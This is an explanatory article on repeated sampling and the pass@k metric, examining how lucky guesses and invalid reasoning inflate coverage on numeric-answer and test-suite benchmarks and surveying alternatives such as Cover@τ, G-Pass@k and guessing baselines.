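# Lucky Guesses and Real Capability in Repeated Sampling: Numeric Answers and Test-Suite Coding Tasks

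## What repeated sampling measures and where luck can enter

Repeated sampling means drawing many independent attempts at the same problem from one language model. The model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every token that could come next. Always choosing the most likely token should produce the same output every time, so repeated sampling instead draws each token at random according to these probabilities, which allows the attempts to differ. A setting called temperature controls how often the draw departs from the most likely token. Researchers often set it near 0.6, run the same prompt a hundred or even ten thousand times, and count the problem as solved if any attempt is correct.

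Weak models can reach high scores with repeated sampling. A model may be able to solve the problem but need several tries, or it may make so many tries that one hits the right answer by luck. How seriously to take the second possibility depends largely on how the benchmark grades each attempt.

### Two ways of marking

On a mathematics problem, a model usually writes out some steps, called a reasoning chain or chain of thought (CoT), before it gives an answer. A final-answer check ignores these steps. A script extracts the last number or expression from the text and compares it with the answer key, allowing for some differences in notation, so that 1/√3 and √3/3 count as the same answer. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022), which tested Google's Minerva models, states that a matching answer counts as correct "independent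 of the quality of the chain-of-thought preceding it".

GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and MATH, a harder set of about 12,000 middle-school and high-school problems, both work like this. So does the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students that researchers also use as a benchmark. According to the Mathematical Association of America (MAA), which runs it, the AIME has 15 questions in three hours, and every answer is an integer from 0 to 999. The answer space, or the set of answers the format allows, therefore has 1,000 members, which anyone can list without reading the question. MATH allows more kinds of answers, including fractions, intervals and algebraic expressions.

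Programming benchmarks use a test suite instead. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems. The model receives the first line of a function and a short description of what it should do, and writes the rest. The evaluator then runs the program in an isolated environment against a set of tests, 7.7 per problem on average, and the attempt fails if any test fails. Chen and colleagues ran the programs because comparing their text with a reference solution works badly. Many different programs do the same job, and an incorrect program can resemble the reference more closely than a correct one does. Later benchmarks apply the same method to larger tasks. In SWE-bench Lite, the model has to fix a reported fault in a real software project, and the evaluator checks the fix by running the project's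 own tests.

Either kind of marking can pass a wrong solution, called a false accept, or fail a correct one, called a false reject.

### pass@k

The usual score for repeated sampling is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts counts as correct, averaged over the problems in a benchmark. Many papers call it coverage. If a model gets a problem right with probability p on each attempt, all k attempts miss with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k.

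Small values of p matter a great deal in repeated sampling. Chen and colleagues printed three HumanEval problems that Codex, their 12-billion-parameter code model, solved with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 per attempt. With one attempt at each problem, the average is 0.36. With a hundred attempts, Codex is practically certain to solve the first two and has a 0.39 chance of solving the third, which raises the average to 0.80. Any further increase must come from the third problem.

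In practice nobody knows p. An evaluator draws n attempts, with n at least as large as k, and counts the c correct ones. The question is then how likely a random handful of k attempts out of those n is to contain a success. There are C(n, k) possible handfuls, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, and C(n − c, k) of them contain only failures. The estimate for one problem is therefore

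1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

With n = 10 attempts, c = 2 successes and k = 3, there are 120 ways to choose three attempts and 56 ways to choose three of the eight failures, so the estimate is 1 − 56/120 ≈ 0.53. If there are fewer than k failures, every set of k attempts contains a success and the estimate is 1.

Putting the observed success rate, 0.2, straight into the earlier formula instead of counting gives 1 − 0.8³ = 0.49. Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut gives estimates that are too low on average, because (1 − p)^k is a convex function of p, so noise in the observed rate inflates the estimated chance of missing every time. Their formula is unbiased, but *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) lists two conditions for using it: the n attempts must be independent draws from the model for the same prompt, and n should be reasonably large relative to k, or the estimate will be unstable. The formula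 is meaningless if n is the number of test cases in a single submission, a confusion the paper sets out to correct.

The score also depends on the sampling settings. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, the best temperature was 0.2 for one attempt and 0.8 for 100 attempts. A higher temperature makes the attempts more varied, which helps pass@k because only one attempt has to succeed.

### From code to mathematics

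The metric comes from code generation. Chen and colleagues credit it to Kulal and colleagues, who used it in 2019 to evaluate the translation of pseudocode into programs. Chen and colleagues added the estimator above. Their main result on HumanEval was that Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each. In a related experiment, a hundred attempts per problem were enough to solve 70.2%.

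Researchers soon applied the idea to mathematics. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), which introduced GSM8K, plotted how many problems a model solved with 1 guess and with 100, and Lewkowycz and colleagues reported pass@k for Minerva a year later. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, extended pass@k to every task that can be marked automatically. *LUMOS* (2026) describes pass@k as a standard metric for mathematical reasoning.

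When the formula was carried over unchanged from code to mathematics, c went from counting programs that pass every test to counting final answers that match. A matching answer is much weaker evidence that the work behind it was sound.

### What a user would get

pass@k takes for granted that somebody can recognise the correct attempt. Chen and colleagues describe it as the result of letting an oracle with prior knowledge of the tests pick the best of k samples. They point out that a programmer using autocomplete has no such oracle and wants to see one suggestion. For Codex-S, a version with further training on standalone functions, the difference was large. At least one of 100 samples passed on 77.5% of the problems, but choosing the sample to which the model itself gave the highest average log-probability solved only 44.5%.

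Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured the same gap in mathematics at a far larger scale. They drew 10,000 attempts at each of 128 random MATH problems from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model of that year. Coverage rose from 82.9% at 100 attempts to 98.44% at 10,000, which is all but two of the problems. They also tried three ways to pick one answer per problem without the answer key: taking the most common answer, taking the answer scored highest by a reward model (a second model trained to score responses), and weighting the votes by those scores. Over the same range of attempts, the method that improved most went from 40.50% to 41.41%.

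Voting stalls when a wrong answer is more common than the right one. If the right answer appears in one attempt out of a hundred and some wrong answer appears in thirty, voting selects the wrong answer, and more attempts only make that result more certain. A person with 10,000 attempts and no answer key would therefore have answered about 41% of these problems correctly by voting, although coverage was above 98%. The model is old now, but the same arithmetic applies to any model whose right answers are rare.

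For code, tests can close this gap if they are available at the time of use. Wang, Cassano and colleagues (2024) argue in *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* that search suits programming because one can run each candidate and keep one that works. Under the assumption that such tests are available, Brown and colleagues raised the share of SWE-bench Lite issues that DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250.

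### Two senses of capability

"The model can solve this problem" may mean that it produces a valid solution at least sometimes, or that it does so reliably. The first sense bears on pass@k at large k, and the second on pass@1. *AGPO* (2026) makes a similar distinction, interpreting large k as the model's exploration boundary and k = 1 as the reliability of its dominant path.

Two models can have the same pass@100 but very different pass@1. Suppose one model has a 1% chance of solving each problem on any given attempt, and another always solves 63% of the problems and never solves the rest. Both score about 63% at pass@100, but at pass@1 the first scores 1% and the second 63%.

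The "sometimes" in the first sense also needs a limit on the number of attempts. Brown and colleagues note that any model that gives every possible text a non-zero probability would reach perfect coverage with unlimited attempts, and Yue and colleagues concede that even drawing tokens uniformly at random would eventually produce a correct reasoning chain. Success can therefore be informative only within a limited number of attempts, such as a few hundred or a few thousand.

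This distinction is central to a current dispute over reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains a model by rewarding the attempts that an automatic check accepts. Yue and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on held-out competition problems before RLVR (the base model) and after 450 training steps (the RL-trained model). After training, pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 28.3%, while pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. They found this pattern across many models and benchmarks, and interpreted it as a gain in reliability but a loss in the range of problems the model can solve. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) therefore recommends reporting the whole curve from k = 1 to k = 256, because pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions.

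But the claim about reach depends on the base model's rare successes being genuine. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) describes pass@k as a direct test of whether a correct reasoning path exists anywhere in the model's output distribution, but counts a response as a success when its final answer is correct. A correct final answer shows that the model can produce that answer, but not that it can reach it through correct reasoning.

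### Lucky hits

A lucky hit is an attempt that passes the check although its reasoning or its program is wrong. An attempt's success probability is p = v + l, where v is the chance of a valid solution and l is the chance of a lucky hit. pass@k depends only on the sum. Even if v is zero and l is very small but positive, the score approaches 1 as k grows, more slowly for smaller l.

When a check looks only at the final answer, a "wrong" attempt is one whose chain of reasoning does not support its answer. Brown and colleagues found an example in GSM8K, a problem about bets on horse races whose answer key gives an average loss of $3 per race, although the correct figure is $3.50. Some of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's attempts still ended in 3, and the check accepted them. The larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct never gave that answer in 10,000 attempts, and it missed full coverage of the benchmark sample because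 of this one problem.

Other cases are harder to classify. Yue and colleagues print a response by Qwen2.5-7B to an AIME question and present it as correct. The question asks how many residents of a town own all four of certain items. After two failed starts, the model sets up a valid equation. It then adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1924 (the sum is 2024) and takes 437 plus twice 234 to be 805 (it is 905). The two errors of 100 cancel, so the model reaches the right answer, 73. A strict reader would call this a lucky hit, while a lenient one would say that the model used a valid method and made two arithmetic slips. Any count of lucky hits therefore depends on how strictly such cases are judged.

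Newer models still sometimes reach right answers through invalid reasoning. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) assembled 32 questions that a baseline model had answered correctly only through invalid reasoning. On this set, the paper reports false positives in 4 of 29 cases for GPT-5-thinking and 12 of 25 for o4-mini. The questions were chosen to elicit this error, so these figures don't measure how often it happens on ordinary problems.

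For a test suite, a lucky hit is a program that passes every test but would fail on some other valid input. One HumanEval problem asks for the sum of the odd elements in even positions of a list, counting positions from zero, and its description gives three examples. A program that adds up all the elements in even positions, without checking whether they are odd, returns the correct 12 and 9 on the first two examples but returns 54 on the third, where the answer is 0. It would have passed if the first two were the only tests. Luck in code therefore depends on which mistakes the suite doesn't test for. Yue and colleagues consider passing all the tests by guesswork nearly impossible because a program has to be right about several inputs at once. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) makes a similar judgement in its scale of how guessable benchmarks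 are, which puts working code and floating-point answers at the least guessable end and small sets of possible answers at the other.

"Luck" has another meaning in recent work on coding agents, which are models that read, edit and test software over many steps. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) labels 10.7% of 1,136 passing runs a "Lucky Pass" because the agent retried blindly, skipped verification or worked in a similarly disordered way. The final patch in such a run may still be correct, and the run is a lucky hit in the sense used here only if the patch is wrong.

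A model that saw a problem and its solution in training may recall the right answer without any valid reasoning. This can look just like a lucky guess, but it results from exposure rather than chance. A well-memorised answer recurs across attempts, so it can raise pass@1 as well as pass@1000, and enlarging the answer space does not prevent this. Using new problems does help, which is why Chen and colleagues wrote HumanEval by hand. They knew of more than ten public repositories with solutions to problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, and Codex had trained on a large share of the public code on GitHub. A memorised program may also be entirely correct, in which case passing the test suite is not an error, even though the model did not work out the solution.

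## How often chance alone finds a numeric answer

Suppose that a model can neither solve a problem nor remember its answer, and that on every attempt it picks one of m possible answers at random, each equally likely. Each attempt then succeeds with probability p = 1/m, and the pass@k formula gives the chance of at least one hit in k attempts as

1 − (1 − 1/m)^k

For large m this is close to 1 − e^(−k/m), so the result depends almost entirely on the ratio of attempts to possible answers. When the number of attempts equals the number of possible answers, the guesser succeeds about 63% of the time.

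The chance of a hit stays below 100% because a random guesser can repeat wrong answers. Someone who tries k of the m possible answers without repeating any has a k/m chance of a hit, which reaches 100% when k equals m. Independent samples from a model can't avoid repeats this way, because each is generated without access to the others.

| Attempts (k) | 1,000 answers, random | 1,000 answers, no repeats | 21 answers, random | 4 answers, random |
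|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.6% | 54.2% | 99.0% |
| 128 | 12.0% | 12.8% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |
| 256 | 22.6% | 25.6% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1,024 | 64.1% | 100% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The columns for 1,000 answers apply to the AIME, which has 1,000 possible answers to each problem. A year of the contest has 30 problems, and *A Theory of LLM Information Susceptibility* (2026) uses 30 from each of 2024 and 2025. With 1,024 random guesses at each problem, the expected score is about 19 out of 30, with a standard deviation of 2.6. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports results on mathematics for up to 1,024 attempts.

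Chance is a much bigger problem with multiple-choice questions. With four options, 16 random guesses almost always include the right one, so *ProxyThinker* (2025) removes every multiple-choice problem from MathVision, a mathematics benchmark, before computing pass@k. Allowing several options to be correct helps only a little. *HardML* (2025) puts the chance of guessing such a question correctly as high as 1/15, which is the chance with four options when any non-empty combination may be right. At that rate, 16 guesses still include the right answer about two times in three.

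One could also limit k. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) stops at k = 32 because more attempts would give flawed reasoning more chances to reach a correct solution by chance. With 32 attempts, a random guesser has about a 3% chance of solving an AIME problem, but about a 79% chance of solving a problem whose answer is known to be an integer from −10 to 10.

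### Why models do not guess evenly

A language model without a solution is more likely to give some allowed answers than others. Its guess rate on a problem, the probability that it produces the correct answer by chance, may therefore be far above or far below 1/m.

The most precise measurements come from asking models for arbitrary numbers. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) asked 18 families of open models for a random integer between 1 and N, and computed the probability of each integer directly from the model's token probabilities rather than by counting sampled replies. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, made these probabilities less even in all 15 families that allowed a comparison. At N = 30, the tuned version of gemma-3-4b, a small Google model, gave 17 with a probability that rounds to 1.000 when its reply had to begin with "Answer: ".

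Ansari found that tuned models avoided round numbers, giving multiples of 10 at most 12% of the probability that an even spread would give them. Untuned models treated them like other numbers. People also avoid multiples of 10 when they try to be random, according to *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025). The finding may not carry over to mathematics questions, because their answers aren't meant to be random.

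The most likely number also varies with the model and the request. In *When Every Choice Is Correct*, Huang and Liu (2026) scored the integers from 1 to 30 as possible answers and found that Qwen3-4B put 79% of the probability on 17. The larger Qwen3-8B split almost all of the probability between 15 and 17. When they asked Qwen3-4B for a number from 1 to 40, only 2% of its sampled replies were 17.

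Models also seem to favour small digits when they calculate. Shao, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Benford's Curse*, tested six open models on seven numerical tasks whose correct answers contain every digit equally often. The digit 1 often made up more than 12% of the digits Mistral-7B wrote, compared with 10% in the correct answers, and the first wrong digit in its mistaken answers leaned even more strongly towards small values. Models can also give a number from the question as a wrong answer. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was asked for the last number in a list ending in 1.81 and 8.26, and answered 1.81. One case doesn't show how common such copying is.

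### When uneven guessing helps

Whether these habits produce more lucky hits depends on the answer key. If the correct answers are spread evenly over m values, a guesser that ignores the question but always picks one of those values has an average guess rate of exactly 1/m, whichever values it favours, because each value is the correct answer to one problem in m.

Under the same conditions, pass@k is highest when a model spreads its guesses evenly across the possible answers. Strongly favouring some answers lowers pass@k, because repeating a wrong answer wastes attempts. A model that always answers 17 would solve about one AIME problem in a thousand, even with unlimited attempts.

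This could affect comparisons of models before and after training. Ansari found that untuned models spread their guesses more evenly than tuned ones. If RLVR also narrows a model's guesses, which Ansari did not test, the base model would get more answers right by luck at large k, even if the two models were equally good at finding valid solutions.

The correct answers can also be unevenly distributed. Suppose that 40% of the answers in an AIME-like set are below 100, and that a model guesses evenly among the integers from 0 to 99. Within 128 attempts, it guesses the correct answer to 29% of the problems, compared with 12% for a model that guesses evenly across the whole range. With 1,024 attempts, it reaches only 40%, compared with 64%, because it never guesses a number above 99.

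Partial reasoning can raise the guess rate much more. Suppose a model correctly works out that an AIME answer is a multiple of 12 below 200 but can get no further, which leaves 17 candidates. Guessing among them at random finds the answer within 16 attempts 62% of the time, compared with 1.6% for guesses from the full range. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) points out that an exact-match check gives no credit for knowing the approximate size of an answer. That is true of any single reply, but over many attempts this knowledge helps because it leaves fewer values to try.

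Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, found many recent models using shortcuts of this general kind, reaching the correct answer by guessing, searching or checking candidates where the problem calls for a derivation. One model wrote "I will bet on a small solution I missed" before proposing a number and checking it. A model judge found such shortcuts in 2.2% of solutions to common problems, 28.3% of solutions to olympiad-level problems and 37.4% of solutions to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert-written questions. Among correct answers alone, the rate ranged from 8.2% to 44.1% across frontier models, with GPT-5.5 at 21.0%.

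These rates measure shortcuts, which are not always lucky guesses. In one example that Ren and colleagues count as a shortcut, the model has to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. It takes the sixth root, about 200,162, and tries nearby primes until a product matches. Since every integer has only one factorisation into primes, a match proves that the answer is right. The true rate of shortcuts is probably higher than reported, because the judge caught only 61% of those that human experts had identified.

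### Fractions, expressions and answers in several parts

MATH answers have no fixed range, but many are still easy to guess. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, sorted about 7,400 MATH problems by the form of the correct answer and estimated how often a random answer of the same form would match. The last column below applies the guessing formula to their rates.

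| Form of the answer | Share of problems | Guess rate | Hit within 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integer from −10 to 10 | 24.4% | 4.76% | 99.8% |
| Other integer from −100 to 100 | 23.0% | 0.50% | 47% |
| Simple fraction | 7.5% | 1.00% | 72% |
| Larger integer | 16.3% | 0 | 0 |
| Expression | 20.9% | 0 | 0 |

At these rates, a guesser who knew the form of each answer would get about 42% of the whole set right within 128 attempts and 56% within 1,024. Wang and colleagues simplify by assigning a rate of zero whenever there is no limit on the possible answers, but a model may well guess √2 or 2π, and a larger integer is easier to guess if the format restricts it to three digits.

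Requiring a fraction as the answer does not always protect well against lucky guesses. Between 0 and 1 there are only 31 fractions in lowest terms with a denominator of 10 or less, and 127 with a denominator of 20 or less. A probability question with a simple answer may therefore be easier to guess than an AIME question. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) describes a probability task from OMEGA, a collection of automatically generated mathematics problems, whose test set contains only 30 different answers. With 8,192 attempts per problem, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached a pass@k of 100% on this task.

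When an answer has several parts that must all be right, their guess rates multiply if the parts are independent. Requiring two integers from −10 to 10 instead of one gives 441 possible combinations and lowers the guess rate from 4.76% to 0.23%. The rate falls less if one part narrows the options for another, such as when the second number must be larger than the first.

Some benchmark designers try to rule out guessing. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) requires answers that a reader could not realistically guess even with several tries. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) rewrites olympiad problems so that their answers are less obvious. The original answer to one problem consists of zeros and ones, and the rewritten version asks for a calculation that gives 1012. Another rewritten problem has the answer 1009. But these numbers are half of 2024 and half of 2018. Contest problems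 often include the current year, so a model might guess 1012 or 1009 more often than their size suggests.

A standard that works for one attempt can also be too weak for many attempts. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* uses a guessing scale that rates an expected pass rate below 10% from guessing as a minimal problem. A guess rate of 1% is well below that limit, but it gives a 92% chance of at least one correct guess within 256 attempts.

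### Valid reasoning and luck together

Most models are neither pure guessers nor perfect solvers. Wen and colleagues describe the mixture with three probabilities. An attempt contains a valid reasoning chain, meaning one that is accurate and complete, with probability p_c. It ends in the correct answer with probability α if the chain is valid and β if it is not. The success probability is then

p = p_c α + (1 − p_c) β

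The first term is the chance of a valid success, and the second is the chance of a lucky hit. β is the guess rate, which includes errors that cancel out and guesses helped by partial reasoning. α can be below 1, for example when the model miscopies its result at the end. Wang and colleagues use the same formula with α = 1.

On a hard problem with p_c = 0.001, α = 1 and β = 0.01, the model finds a valid solution once in a thousand attempts, and one in a hundred of its other attempts reaches the right answer by luck. Then p = 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01 = 0.01099, and about 91% of correct answers are lucky. With 256 attempts, the chance of at least one correct answer is 94%, but the chance of at least one valid solution is only 23%.

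Changing β does not affect the 23%, but it changes the score substantially. With β = 0.001, pass@256 is 40% and half of the correct answers are lucky. With β = 0.0001, pass@256 is 25% and about one correct answer in eleven is lucky. Most correct answers are therefore lucky when β is larger than p_c. If the model instead finds a valid chain on 10% of attempts, a guess rate of 0.01 has little effect on pass@256, because 256 attempts will almost certainly include a valid solution.

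We can measure only the sum p from final answers. To separate valid successes from lucky ones, we need either an independent estimate of β or a check of the reasoning. CoT-Pass@K attempts the latter.

The same ambiguity affects what a model learns from RLVR. Wen and colleagues consider GRPO, an RLVR algorithm that samples a group of attempts at each problem and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. They prove that, if α is larger than β and the group is large, training makes valid chains more likely on average. In the example above, a valid chain has an expected reward of 1, an invalid one has 0.01, and the average is 0.011. Training therefore makes invalid chains less likely on average, even though most rewarded attempts are invalid.

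But real groups are small. With 16 attempts, a group contains no correct answer 84% of the time. Wang and colleagues show that when a group contains exactly one correct attempt, GRPO gives it √15 (about 3.9) times the weight that a correct attempt would get in a group where half were correct. In this example, that single correct attempt is a lucky guess ten times out of eleven.

Wen and colleagues also expect β to fall as training goes on, which could also explain the drop that Yue and colleagues found at pass@256. If β fell from 0.01 to 0.001 on problems like the one above, pass@256 would drop from 94% to 40% even if valid solutions stayed just as common. Pass@k is not enough to tell whether this happened, since fewer valid solutions could produce the same drop.

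### What a success count proves

Suppose a model gives the right answer to an AIME problem in 7 of 1,024 attempts. If its guess rate on this problem is 1/1000, guessing should produce about one lucky hit, and it would produce seven or more in only about one in 10,000 sets of 1,024 attempts, so the count is strong evidence against guessing. If its guess rate is 1/100, guessing should produce about ten lucky hits, and it would produce seven or more almost nine times out of ten, so the same count is no evidence against guessing.

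The uniform rate of 1/1000 is therefore a poor standard unless there is reason to think the model guesses each number equally often. Comparing the right answer's count with the wrong answers' counts helps. If several wrong numbers also appear seven times or more, the right answer doesn't stand out from the model's ordinary guesses. The case for something other than guessing is stronger if no wrong number appears more than twice, but even then the model may have remembered the answer or narrowed it down without a valid solution.

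Testing many problems calls for a stricter standard. At a guess rate of 1/1000, a pure guesser has a 2.0% chance of getting four or more hits in 1,024 attempts, which would usually count as statistically significant for one problem. Across 30 problems, the guesser has a 46% chance of reaching four hits on at least one. Across 500 problems, it would reach four hits on about ten.

The Bonferroni correction, the simplest one, divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. Keeping the chance of any false alarm below 5% would require six hits per problem in a set of 30 problems and seven in a set of 500. This stricter threshold misses more of the problems that the model really can solve but rarely does. With p_c = 0.001 and no lucky guesses, the model would produce only about one correct answer in 1,024 attempts and would almost never pass the test.

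A count of zero is also inconclusive. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, note that the pass@k estimate is then zero for every k, although the true success probability may not be. A model with a 0.1% success probability fails all 1,024 attempts 36% of the time. Zero hits in 1,024 attempts rule out only success probabilities above about 0.3%, at 95% confidence.

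More attempts make the estimate for each problem more precise, but they don't make up for a small number of problems. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 attempts at each. When they used the average success rate to estimate performance on other tasks of the same kind, its standard error was 0.073. Treating the 400 attempts as if they came from 400 separate tasks gave 0.025, which is far too small. An AIME evaluation with 30 problems and 1,024 attempts at each has the same limitation.

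### Requiring repeated success

One can count only the problems that a model solves often enough, instead of testing each problem for luck. Dragoi and colleagues propose Cover@τ, the share of problems on which the success probability p is at least τ. For example, Cover@0.2 counts the problems that the model gets right on at least 20% of attempts. In practice, one estimates p as the proportion of correct answers in a large sample.

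Cover@τ also shows what pass@k measures at large k. Write G(τ) for Cover@τ. For a single problem, 1 − (1 − p)^k is equal to the integral of k(1 − τ)^(k−1) from τ = 0 to τ = p. Averaging over all problems gives

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) G(τ) dτ

The factor k(1 − τ)^(k−1) is the density of the Beta(1, k) distribution, so pass@k is an average of Cover@τ over all thresholds, with weights that depend on k. At k = 1, every threshold has the same weight, so pass@1 is the area under the Cover@τ curve. At k = 256, thresholds below 0.01 have 92% of the weight. As k grows without limit, all of the weight moves towards a threshold of zero, and pass@k approaches the share of problems with any non-zero success probability, whether it comes from valid solutions or from luck.

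Dragoi and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with versions of it they trained using several RLVR methods. They used five OMEGA tasks, whose test problems differed systematically from the training problems, and an integration task from Reasoning Gym, another collection of generated problems. In the table, PPO and GSPO are alternatives to GRPO, while KL-Cov and Unlikeliness are methods meant to keep the model's attempts varied during training.

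| Model | OMEGA: pass@1 | OMEGA: Cover@0.2 | OMEGA: Cover@0.8 | Integration: pass@1 | Integration: Cover@0.2 | Integration: Cover@0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLVR | 8.34 | 14.94 | 1.10 | 49.67 | 55.67 | 39.67 |
| GRPO | 17.86 | 22.66 | 11.98 | 59.66 | 66.00 | 48.67 |
| GSPO | 18.00 | 20.26 | 15.36 | 56.14 | 57.67 | 48.00 |
| PPO | 18.38 | 22.66 | 13.68 | 57.94 | 60.00 | 55.67 |
| KL-Cov | 28.34 | 33.58 | 23.34 | 58.55 | 62.00 | 56.33 |
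| Unlikeliness | 17.02 | 20.94 | 11.94 | 43.98 | 51.67 | 34.00 |

On OMEGA, the model before RLVR solves 14.94% of the problems in at least one of every five attempts (Cover@0.2), but only 1.10% in at least four of every five (Cover@0.8). Every RLVR method improves both figures. The choice of threshold can change how the methods rank. On the integration task, GRPO is best at Cover@0.2 but third at Cover@0.8, behind KL-Cov and PPO.

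The probability task gives the clearest contrast with pass@k. On its harder test set, the model before RLVR beats the trained models when given many attempts, and it also does well at thresholds below 0.01. Its score drops sharply by a threshold of 0.025, so most of its advantage comes from problems that it gets right less than once in 40 attempts. Lucky guesses would produce this curve, but so would rare valid solutions.

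The main objection to a threshold is that it removes rare but valid successes along with lucky ones. Of the three HumanEval problems described earlier, Cover@0.2 would count only the one that Codex solves on nine attempts out of ten. Even one success in 200 attempts may be useful if someone can recognise a valid solution. A threshold therefore measures reliability and cannot show whether a model can ever solve a problem.

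Milletarì and Kundu's results also show that models' scores can converge at large k without numeric guessing. They compared Qwen-3.8-27b before and after reinforcement learning on business tasks in which the model works with software tools. Training raised the average success rate in all five areas tested, by 3.9 to 14.5 percentage points. At pass@5, the overall difference was no longer statistically significant, and at pass@20 it had almost disappeared. They interpret this to mean that training made the model more reliable on tasks it could already solve.

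Other metrics require repeated success within a fixed number of attempts. *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced G-Pass@k, the probability that at least a share τ of k attempts are correct. As τ approaches zero, one success is enough and the metric becomes pass@k. With k = 16 and τ = 0.5, the model needs at least eight correct answers. Random guessing achieves this on 2.7% of four-option questions and practically never on AIME problems.

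Liu and colleagues found large drops in scores when they counted a problem as solved only if all 16 attempts were correct. On a set of AIME 2024 problems, OpenAI's o1-mini averaged 60.3% on single attempts but scored 15.6% under this rule. DeepSeek R1 fell from 81.1% to 69.5% on LiveMathBench, a set of recent competition and examination problems. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the figures are weak evidence of how reliable current models are.

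Requiring repeated success filters out scattered guesses well, but it doesn't filter out a guess the model makes every time. A model that always guesses 17 will be right every time on a problem whose answer is 17, and a model that always chooses option B will pass any threshold on the questions where B is correct. Drawing more samples from the same prompt will never reveal that these answers are guesses.

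Changing the question can expose a model that always gives the same answer. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues, 2025) shuffles the options, removes some of the wrong ones or adds "none of the above", and counts a question only if the model answers a minimum share of the versions correctly. A five-option question produces 26 versions. When every version had to be answered correctly, GPT-4o lost at least 10 percentage points on a medical benchmark. A model that always chooses B fails this test when the correct answer moves to another position. Similarly, changing the quantities in a numeric problem so that the correct answer changes would expose a model that always answers 17.

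## Experiments that guess without reasoning

Some answers are more common than others, both in models' outputs and in answer keys, so the size of the answer space does not determine how often a model guesses correctly. Researchers have therefore tested guessing on real benchmarks. One kind of guesser submits a list of common answers without reading the problem. Another is a language model that reads the problem but must answer without a reasoning chain.

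### A fixed list of answers

In *Keep Guessing?*, Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2024) built a baseline for MATH that doesn't use the problem text. They ranked final answers by how often they occur in the benchmark's training problems. Given k guesses, the baseline submits the k most common answers to every test problem, with no random sampling. Its pass@k is the share of test problems whose answer is among those k.

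*Keep Guessing?* ran the baseline on the 128 MATH problems that Brown and colleagues had used, and compared it with their existing samples from Llama 3, Gemma and Pythia models, using up to 1,000 attempts per problem. It left out GSM8K because about ten attempts are enough for high coverage there, according to the paper's 2025 version.

The ten most common training answers are 2, 1, 3, 6, 5, 4, 8, 0, 12 and 10. The most common fraction, 1/2, ranks 17th, and the most common negative number, −1, ranks 22nd. √3 and √2 are also in the top 100. Integers make up 85% of the top 100 answers but only about 49% of the top 1,000.

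Yona and colleagues also tried guessing the integers from 1 to k, a cruder list that requires no knowledge of the training answers. It did about as well as the frequency list for the first hundred guesses. After that, the frequency list did better because it began to include common fractions and negative numbers.

The frequency list solved 73% of the test problems with 1,000 guesses, more than any of the eight Pythia models, a family of small open models from 2023. Brown and colleagues had found that Pythia-160M solved 0.27% of the problems with one attempt and 57% with 10,000. That increase may not reflect a large hidden ability, because the list does not depend on the question and still solved more of the same problems with a tenth of the attempts.

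### Normalised coverage

To show how much a model adds to guessing, Yona and colleagues rescale its coverage:

normalised coverage = (C_model − C_list) / (1 − C_list)

Here C_model and C_list are the pass@k of the model and of the list for the same k. A model that solves every problem scores 1, one that equals the list scores 0, and one that does worse than the list scores below 0. Llama-3-70B-Instruct solved 97% of the problems with 1,000 attempts, so its normalised coverage is (0.97 − 0.73)/0.27 = 0.89. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 94%, which gives 0.78.

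The 0.89 can be read as the share of problems the model really solves, assuming it does exactly as well as the list on the rest. Under that assumption, a model that solves a share s has coverage s + (1 − s)C_list, and solving for s gives the formula above. But nobody knows how well the model guesses on the problems it can't solve. The true share is higher than 0.89 if it guesses worse than the list, and lower if partial reasoning makes its guesses better.

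A second comparison does not depend on that assumption. The list lacks the answers to 27% of the problems. Even if the model solved every problem whose answer is on the list, those problems would account for only 73 of its 97 percentage points. At least 24 points must therefore come from the 27% that the list misses, which means the model found the right answer to at least 89% of those problems. Llama-3-70B-Instruct could not have scored 97% just by running through common answers, although it may still have reached some of the rarer answers through invalid reasoning.

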